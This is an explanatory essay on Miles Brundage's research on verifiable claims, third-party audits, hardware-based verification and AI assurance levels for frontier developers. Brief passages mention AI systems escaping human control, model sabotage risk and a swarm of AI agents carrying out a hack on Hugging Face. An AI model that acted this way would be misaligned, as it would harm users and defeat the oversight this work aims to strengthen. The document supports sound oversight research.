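# Miles Brundage's work on verifiable claims about AI development

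## What makes a claim about AI development verifiable, and why that matters

Companies that develop AI make many public statements about how they test their systems, protect them from theft, and use the data that users type in, but most of the evidence stays inside the company. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who has worked since 2019 on how outsiders could check such statements. He joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a research scientist in 2018. He later became head of policy research, then an adviser on how ready the company and the world were for more capable AI. He left in October 2024 for more independence and freedom to publish, as he explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most capable AI systems. It launched in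 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

The idea behind AVERI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report published in April 2020 with 59 authors. The report started from the problem that more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The project began at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, companies and civil society discussed trust in AI development generally. Reviewers' comments on the drafts later led the authors to narrow the subject to claims. Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger were equal lead authors, and the other 54 did not necessarily endorse the whole report. In the announcement by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, Belfield said that almost all developers wanted to act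 responsibly, but that it was unclear what they could concretely do.

### A statement that someone could show to be false

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to be falsifiable and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. "Our model is safe" is too vague to qualify, because no agreed observation would count against it. "No manager here has ever privately wished a test result away" is precise enough, but an outsider could collect almost no evidence about it. A verifiable claim can still be false, as when a company says it deleted a dataset on 1 March but the dataset is still on a server.

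Computer scientists use "verify" more strictly than the 2020 paper *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* does. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property, and the result is certain as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The paper describes such techniques as in their infancy for machine learning. Brundage and his coauthors expected evidence to make most claims about AI development more or less probable, rather than certain.

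Transparency means making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. This doesn't guarantee verifiability, because a company can publish thousands of pages and still leave its main claims uncheckable. An auditor can also verify a claim without much public transparency, by reading confidential material and publishing only the conclusion. Trustworthiness is broader than transparency or verifiability, since a company could scrupulously document bad aims. Brundage and his co-authors use the word narrowly, for a developer that routinely supplies enough evidence for its claims, but they grant that a developer's values, its dealings with affected communities and the recourse it offers them also matter.

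An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists six claims that a developer might make. The paper does not grade them, but notes that claims in this field are often too vague to assess from public information. The six vary widely in how well they meet the definition of a verifiable claim.

The claim "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" is relatively easy to verify. The protocols exist in writing, so one log entry showing a use outside them would refute the claim, and complete, clean logs would support it. A break-in would refute the claim that a company's cloud services are secure, but without one the claim is hard to assess because it doesn't specify whether they are secure against an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. The promise to weigh the risks of publishing a system with "appropriately qualified third parties" is only partly verifiable,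 because it is possible to check whether outsiders took part, but the promise doesn't define who counts as qualified.

Promises about intention are harder to verify. A developer might promise not to build or sell systems "intended to cause harm", but a firm that sells surveillance software can sincerely describe its intention as public safety. One suppressed study would refute the promise to assess and report any harmful social impact, but supporting that promise requires showing that nothing is missing. The promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests" can't be verified at all, because people disagree about what those interests are and a company can describe nearly anything it does as serving them.

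Five of the six claims are also promises. Evidence can't prove that a company will keep a promise, but outsiders can check whether it has kept it so far and whether it would gain by breaking it. For that reason, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" counts a developer's incentives as evidence.

### Repairing a vague claim

The report borrows a method from safety engineering for turning vague claims into better ones. Regulators of dangerous technology often require an assurance case, which is a documented argument that something, such as a nuclear plant, is safe. The regulators then challenge that argument. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) is a widely used framework for writing assurance cases. A claim is an assertion about a system or part of it. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, testing or formal analysis. An argument explicitly links the evidence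 to the claim, and it can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A claim that supports a larger one is a subclaim, and a claim asserted without justification is labelled an assumption.

For example, the failed promise about society's interests can be rewritten by first breaking it into more specific claims. Those interests plausibly include having outsiders look for dangerous flaws in a powerful system before its public release. This gives the claim "outsiders test our models before release", but a developer could satisfy it with an afternoon's demonstration for a friendly professor.

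So the loose words need to be replaced with definite ones, a step that CAE calls concretion. The claim might then read: "Before each model release in 2027, a security firm with no stake in our company will test the model for at least 20 working days. On release day we will publish every finding that the firm rates as serious and that we have not fixed." A critic could refute this claim by showing that the company released a model after 12 days of testing, or that it left a single serious finding both unfixed and unpublished.

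The evidence would include the contract, the security firm's ownership records, access logs, the testers' own list of findings, and a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code computed from its files that changes when the files change. The fingerprint matters because the public uses a different copy from the one tested, possibly after a last round of training. CAE's term for applying a result from one object to another is substitution, which is valid only if the two are equivalent in the relevant respects. Matching fingerprints and complete logs would establish the 20 days of testing more or less deterministically. Whether 20 days is long enough to find the serious flaws is a matter of probability and depends on how good the testers are. The claim that the testers felt free to report their findings remains an assumption until the company supports it with evidence, such as a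 contract clause protecting them.

The revised claim can be checked, but it leaves out nearly everything else people might mean by society's interests, such as jobs, privacy, and who ends up with power.

### Ten recommendations and what followed

The 2020 report makes ten recommendations for producing this kind of evidence. Four concern institutions: a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of AI incidents. Three concern software: requirements for audit trails (traceable logs of how developers built and ran a system), research into interpretability (why a model produces the outputs it does), and machine learning tools that protect personal data. The last three concern hardware: security features for AI chips, precise measurement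 of the computing power a project uses, and public money for computing power so that academics can test industry's claims.

Red teaming advanced most at OpenAI, where Brundage worked. He credits the teams he led there with starting the company's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. Twitter ran a bounty programme in 2021 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and AI developers have since offered payments for ways around their models' safeguards.

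Incident sharing began modestly, with a database that the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, was building in 2020 from publicly known cases. The five lead authors, with others, argued for it again the next year in the journal *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) lists incident sharing and auditing among the mechanisms that could help verify developers' trustworthiness.

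A much deeper case came in August 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in usage credits on AI systems to help read them, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limits. Outsiders saw the raw records, which is more than Brundage and his coauthors could count on in 2020. But they depended on AI readers whose reliability they doubted, and on the company under investigation for the capacity to run them.

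### Scrutiny and standards

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* opens by arguing that the people AI affects should be able to scrutinise developers' claims. AI development can harm these people or deprive them of benefits. They, or the governments and civil society groups that represent them, have to decide whether to use a system, restrict it or leave it alone. If nobody can check what the developer says, they make that decision without relevant information, and some trust blindly while others reject blindly. With stakes this large, the paper calls that position "ethically untenable".

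The factual premises look solid. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already pointed out that consumers cannot evaluate aviation software and will do no better with complex AI models. Waiting for accidents to show which systems are dangerous is a poor alternative when an accident may be irreversible. The moral premise achieves less than it might seem to, because it gives people a right to inspect AI systems that many of them will not use. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that consumers who say they care about privacy keep choosing convenience.

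Verifiable claims can raise standards even if only some people check them. Buyers, regulators and campaigners can sensibly insist on a practice only if they can tell whether a developer really follows it. They can then make it a condition of a purchase or permit, which gives developers a reason to adopt it and improves conduct across the field. The report's model is aviation, where passengers' trust in an aircraft rests on the technology, norms, laws and institutions around it far more than on the manufacturer's publicity. Askell and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety when customers cannot find out how safe a product is.

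The argument is weak where it assumes that people who can insist on verifiable claims will do so. In aviation, regulators insist on everyone's behalf. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) acknowledges that having a way to check a claim does not mean anyone will demand the check.

### Two firms that cannot see each other

The remaining argument concerns competitors and comes from the 2019 paper Brundage wrote with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield when all three were at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time, and where being first is an advantage, the lost time may hurt more than the money. A firm that expects its rivals to cut corners would fall behind by being careful, so it cuts corners too, and its rivals do the same for the same reason. The firms end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other but with riskier products, although each would have preferred that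 everyone take care. Verification matters here because each firm is acting on its beliefs about the others, and evidence can change those beliefs.

Askell and colleagues put this as a game between two firms. Let *p* be the probability, in one firm's estimation, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the firm's payoff if both are careful, *b* its payoff if it is careful and the rival cuts corners, *c* its payoff if it cuts corners and the rival is careful, and *d* its payoff if both cut corners. Care is rational when

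*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

A firm is more likely to take care when it has more confidence in its rival (a higher *p*), more to gain from mutual care (*a*), less to lose from being the only careful one (*b*), less to gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), or more to lose when everybody cuts corners (*d*). The paper leaves the payoffs as letters, so the numbers below are only an illustration and don't measure any real company. They show one firm's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

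| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm cuts corners** | 3 | 2 |

The firm's expected payoff is 4*p* from taking care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from cutting corners. Taking care is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. A firm that gives its rival even odds of taking care expects 2 from care and 2.5 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. If credible evidence about the rival's testing raises its confidence to 80 per cent, care is worth 3.2 and cutting corners 2.8, so it takes care. Only the firm's information has changed, not its values or the payoffs. The rival faces the same choice, so each firm needs credible evidence about the other.

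If the payoff for exploiting a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, cutting corners is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Care would then be the better choice only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a firm that is certain its rival will be careful does better by cutting corners, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with a payoff of 3 a stag hunt. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of evidence about the rival makes care the better choice. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 1 for cutting corners.

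Evidence is needed even where corner-cutting is penalised, because nobody can penalise what they cannot detect. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly need it too. Askell and colleagues note that the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, but a firm can retaliate only against conduct it knows about.

Much therefore depends on whether the real prize is closer to the 3 or the 5, which the paper does not settle. It treats whether AI development will produce a collective action problem as an open question. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though it cites work finding that late entrants often do better, and it expects the temptation to cheat to grow when the leaders are close together. It also acknowledges that its model is simplified, since companies can take more or less care and can cut corners without meaning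 to. The debate over autonomous weapons suggests that the belief *p* matters in practice, because some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring each other as a reason not to accept strict rules.

Developers would have to keep providing evidence over time, because a clean audit in March says little about September. Brundage made this point when he left OpenAI, saying that people assume others will cut corners and cannot tell whether they do, or think those others will change their minds later. He still holds the basic argument, and *The Launch of AVERI* again lists, among the things that make AI go well, trust that rivals will follow common standards so that no one can get ahead by cutting corners.

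### What checking may crowd out

If companies get credit for claims that outsiders can check, they will make more of those claims and fewer that outsiders can't check. Companies would publicize the security firm's 20 days of work and auditors would examine it, but neither would address whether anyone should have built the model.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that "not all important claims admit verification." Narrow properties, such as a score on one safety metric, are easier to verify than general ones, such as overall safety, but the general ones tend to matter more to society. For claims that can't be verified, it looks to governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

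Conceding that the method has a limit does not answer the objection that it does damage by drawing effort away from whatever lies beyond that limit. The report has no evidence on whether this happens. CAE offers a partial defence, because a complete assurance case states the large claim at the top and labels the unsupported steps as assumptions, so a reader can see how little of "society's interests" 20 days of testing covers. This defence fails if the company publishes only the one verified subclaim, which it will often have a strong incentive to do.

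A claim can also fail its check without consequence. In 2020, Brundage and his coauthors expected this wherever the people harmed lack the power to force a correction, which was one reason they thought regulation necessary. In late 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) described audits as producing information that other people must use before anyone is held to account. That same month, Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argued that outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

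## Computing hardware as a source of evidence

Most of the evidence for a claim such as "outsiders tested this model for 20 days" consists of records usually kept by the company making the claim. Brundage and his co-authors looked to hardware for evidence that is harder to invent. A chip can perform only a known maximum number of operations per second. Chips are also made from physical materials that others can count and track, whereas data, code and finished models are very easy to copy.

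*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* made three hardware proposals: security features for AI chips, detailed measurement of the computing power (compute) used by a single project, and publicly funded compute for academics.

### How a distant machine shows what it is running

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. iPhones, for example, keep face-recognition data in one. Enclaves matter more when the machine belongs to someone else, such as a cloud company, which could in theory read its customers' data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Remote attestation guards against such a swap by having the machine send the customer a signed statement of what software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that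 Brundage co-wrote, explains the process.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
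3. As the software loads, each layer computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the next layer before handing over control.
4. The chip signs a report containing these hashes.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They send their data only if everything matches.

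A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so the customer needs software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash. "This machine is running this program" is then an excellent verifiable claim, because a single mismatched hash refutes it. Attestation provides no evidence about whether the program is safe.

The customer still has to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is secret, and believe it won't collude with the cloud company. A bug in any layer of the software can also defeat the protection. By 2020, researchers had broken the assumptions behind some enclaves.

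*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites a test in which using an enclave slowed training only slightly. A small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes per pass through its training data inside the enclave and 12.3 minutes outside, though its accuracy also fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. The larger obstacle was that enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware, and adding them to each new AI chip design would be expensive. Nvidia has since built the feature into its H100, a widely used AI chip.

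### Testing a model without seeing it

When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he raised a problem that enclaves might help with, which is how a company can demonstrate that its systems are safe without exposing information that is valuable or open to misuse. Outside evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a model through the company's ordinary online service, the company receives them and could train on them, even by accident. If the company instead gives the evaluators the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it risks losing its most valuable asset. Trask and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

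A double-blind evaluation puts the weights and the questions into an enclave that neither side can look inside. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out the idea with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at risk. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built an academic prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves.

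The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect became public on 27 August 2026. AVERI evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the design as the result of nearly a decade of development. Two of the people involved, Andrew Trask and DeepMind's William Isaac, attended the 2019 workshop that led to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

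The evaluation used an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Each side checked the signed hashes, uploaded its material and approved the code before anything ran. Approval was difficult because each side's code could also contain trade secrets, and nobody should approve code they can't read. The designers therefore let a party black out sections of its code as long as those sections used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could then be confident that the hidden code wouldn't leak the questions, without knowing exactly what it did.

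Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they take from earlier work on the H100. According to MINT Research's summary of the technical report, the people needed for legal agreements and code review were a greater expense.

The same summary describes two important departures from the design. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from openly available components was too much work, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from source.

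These departures matter because Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under evaluation. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company is a third party with little reason to cheat. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The hardware made this claim much more likely to be true, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of it.

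The public also learned nothing about how safe Gemini is, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was already more than a year old, and it fitted on one chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues want to try encrypted clusters next.

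Enclaves suit secrets that a computer can process, such as weights and test questions. They would have helped less with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw confidential evidence and published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers still had to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed.

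### Counting operations

An enclave provides evidence about one computation. Measuring compute could help an auditor find computations that a company hasn't mentioned. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that an auditor might notice that a company had more computing power available than it reported using on a project.

As an illustration, suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they run at 40% utilisation, meaning that they do 40% of the work they could do in theory. The total is

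10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer reports using 3 × 10²⁴ operations on the project under audit. That leaves about 7.4 × 10²⁴, or 71% of the total, to explain.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. The chips could have been used to answer customers' questions, run failed experiments or train an unrelated model. They could also have been used for a training run that the developer left out of its report. The estimate is also uncertain. At 20% utilisation the gap shrinks to about 2.2 × 10²⁴, and at roughly 12% it disappears. Matching figures wouldn't clear the developer either, because it could have rented chips elsewhere or started from someone else's model. The comparison gives the auditor a specific question to ask and a rough idea of how much computation the answer should account for.

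Better measurement would narrow estimates of how much compute a company used. In 2020 companies had no standard way to count it. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation takes much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so two honest companies could report very different totals for similar work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that would verifiably report the amount of compute used in training and the location and layout of the chips, but it leaves open how best to build such hardware.

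In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a company log every computing job across its operations, recording details such as chip type, hours used, user and model. It would then publish how much computing went to making AI more capable and how much to other work. They don't think these logs alone could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the total, the developer in the illustration could still hide about 6 × 10²³ operations.

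Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. The snapshot covers more of the company than the single-project trial that Brundage and his co-authors requested. The figures are self-reported for now, but Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

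Outsiders need their own computing power to check many of the claims AI developers make. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that academics could use it to replicate systems, stress-test them and run automated searches for hidden flaws. It recommends government funding over company support, which may rise and fall with profits. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it depended on OpenAI for higher usage limits, which shows why the source of computing power matters.

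Replicating the largest systems would be much more expensive. On the chips in the illustration, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, checking one claim this way would cost roughly $140 million. The same public money would pay for far more testing of existing models, but academics would also need access to those models.

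### What compute reveals about capability

Counting operations would be less useful if the count were a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

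Better algorithms make compute a weaker proxy for capability. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A regulator who sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations this year would miss an equally capable model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and would need to know how fast to lower it. Compute would still matter, since Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and more of it helps a company find better algorithms.

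Kaplan considers another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It captures the effect of better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan himself sees drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss.

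He also wrote that outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, which is a good reason to want measured figures. A claim such as "We trained this model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" is precise enough to refute, and complete hardware logs could show whether it is true. Without those logs, outsiders who accept the claim are only replacing their own guesses with the company's statement.

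Even the meaning of the statement was unclear at first. The day after it appeared, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that it had taken a clarification on Twitter to establish that the total included reinforcement learning. Another user pointed out that the statement covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. A common standard for reporting compute would have answered both points in advance.

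### Agreements between states

The post by backslashN called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Governments have the same problem as the competing firms in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's model, and no higher authority can punish those that cheat. An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains that states usually enforce arms control by threatening to respond to violations in kind. The appendix calls hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", but presents this as an exploratory idea with major practical obstacles.

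*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Brundage and others, develops the idea that computing hardware can provide evidence about AI development. It argues that compute is detectable, because large collections of chips are hard to hide; excludable, because suppliers can refuse to provide chips; and quantifiable, because chips have measurable speeds. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. The paper compares compute with uranium, which inspectors already track.

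Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine which agreements states could check. Brundage is the fifth of the 27 authors of this Oxford Martin School report, who appear in approximate order of contribution. They give these judgements, among others:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
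| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One scheme for data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware and set up a separate facility that all sides had inspected. That facility could check sensitive material without revealing it, which is close to what the Gemini evaluation attempted on one chip. But the stakes would be much higher, and rival governments could hardly accept verification that relied on one side's services.

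*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about the present. It proposes a treaty that limits training compute, supported by tracking where chips are and checking how their owners use them, and judges that this plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. It also concedes that new development methods would make the plan less effective, which is the danger Kaplan's figures indicate.

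Harack and colleagues try to allow for this by assuming from the start that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers may be able to spread training across many small data centres. They therefore propose monitoring small sites as well as large ones. The 10,000 chips in the earlier illustration would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so a treaty that covered only the very largest sites could miss a frontier model. Including small sites may be technically sound, but it requires much more monitoring.

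Brundage had seen part of this difficulty in June 2025, when he considered proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. Such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. He supports the idea and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, but he expected tracking the ten largest data centres to be far easier than tracking the top 100 or 1,000.

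Brundage was writing while Iran was being bombed, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors with access there and most people accepted its main findings. Inspection could not settle what to do about a country that might break the rules. It also left what he calls a "last mile" problem, because inspectors could measure large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb to leave time for negotiation, but Brundage thought it plausible, though far from certain, that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds.

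Brundage's example of the last mile in AI is a company that disables an important safety feature because it is slowing down the automation of its research. Inspectors who only counted chips would probably miss this, since the same machines could keep doing the same amount of work.

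## Third-party audits and the four levels of assurance

The 2020 report on verifiable claims proposed that auditors read a company's internal records, question its staff and test the systems it runs. Somebody would have to do this to find out, for example, that the company had switched off a safety feature. The report described auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's past or present behaviour fits the relevant principles, regulations or norms. In a third-party audit, an external and independent body does the assessment.

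The report listed four possible forms of auditing. An independent body could audit companies with government backing and the power to impose sanctions. Government agencies could conduct the audits themselves. Private experts could do it, alone or in groups. Or a company could audit itself and publish some of the results, although this would not be a third-party audit by the report's definition. Nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, and it wasn't clear who would pay, so the report recommended only a task force to study the options.

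### From checking claims to examining companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious plan. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require deep but secure access to non-public information. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies managed risk.

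Evaluation against standards matters because a company can pass a check of its claims by claiming very little. If it promises only to test each model before release, an auditor who verifies that promise has to report success even if the tests were weak. An auditor could identify weak tests by comparing them with an outside standard, but few such standards exist. Brundage and colleagues note that regulations generally require companies to have safety policies but put few demands on their content. For now, auditors would often be comparing a company's conduct with its own policy.

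An audit would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from deleting a user's files to escaping human control. Failures of information security include the theft of a model's weights. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to the paper, these categories cover every incident in the latest 300 entries of the AI Incident Database that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The list deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as economic upheaval and the loss of skills that people stop practising.

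What auditors were meant to examine also changed. The 2020 definition referred to an organisation's behaviour, but most of the examples were individual systems, such as self-driving cars and search engines. In May 2025, Brundage argued in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that outsiders should ask less often whether a particular model is safe and more often whether the company that built it will cause catastrophic risks.

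He gave several reasons. Whether a thief can steal a model depends partly on things like whether employees may open work accounts on their own phones, which testing the model can't reveal. Repeated requests to find flaws in a piece of software could come from its maintainers or from people planning to attack it, and the company needs staff who can investigate which. A company may also keep its most capable model for internal use, so a review that begins only when a product launch approaches would miss that model.

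Brundage also argued that policies and culture change more slowly than models, which gives auditors with limited time something more stable to assess. This is the weakest of his reasons, because a stable policy doesn't show that anyone follows it. He accepted that auditors must at least sometimes examine individual systems in detail.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company by only one of its parts. The model that auditors examine may behave better than the company's other models. The company may change the filters or tools around a model after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may contribute to harm as part of an agent that takes many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly, and a thief could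 then run the model without any of the safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An audit confined to OpenAI's released models would not have covered it.

Findings about a company can also become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model's filters block requests for attack code would expire when the company changed the filters, and an auditor would have to review the change before anyone relied on the finding again.

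### The four levels

The 2026 paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The grade is separate from how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can examine the weights and everything else inside the model. Grey-box access is in between.

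| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with and without its safety filters; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Most of what the company tells them |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of compute use and of decisions; interviews across departments | That the parts they sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
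| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; facilities, at short notice; full access for several independently chosen teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

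AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch fraud, and the paper calls AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because rival governments might one day rely on it. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

Brundage and his co-authors regard AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, and in January 2026 they expected it to be ready by the middle of the year. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult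 and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company says, "We don't internally use any model that has failed our misuse tests." One counterexample would refute this claim, but confirming it requires accounting for every model the company runs.

At AAL-1, auditors could run their own misuse tests on several versions of one system and read the company's description of its testing. They might discover that staff were using a version that had failed, which would refute the claim. If they found nothing, they could say only that they had seen no violation involving that system. They would be relying on the company's statement that no other models existed.

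At AAL-2, they could repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of who approved each model, and ask staff in different departments what happens when a model fails. This would probably expose a company that had a rule and routinely ignored it. Occasional violations are harder to catch. Imagine that the company uses 40 models internally and that 2 of them failed the tests. If the auditors pick 10 at random, the probability that they miss both is

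(30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56.

So they would more likely than not find nothing wrong. Checking 20 models would reduce that probability to about 0.24. Both figures assume that the company's list of 40 models is complete and that the auditors choose the sample. If the company chose the sample, it could hide both violations every time.

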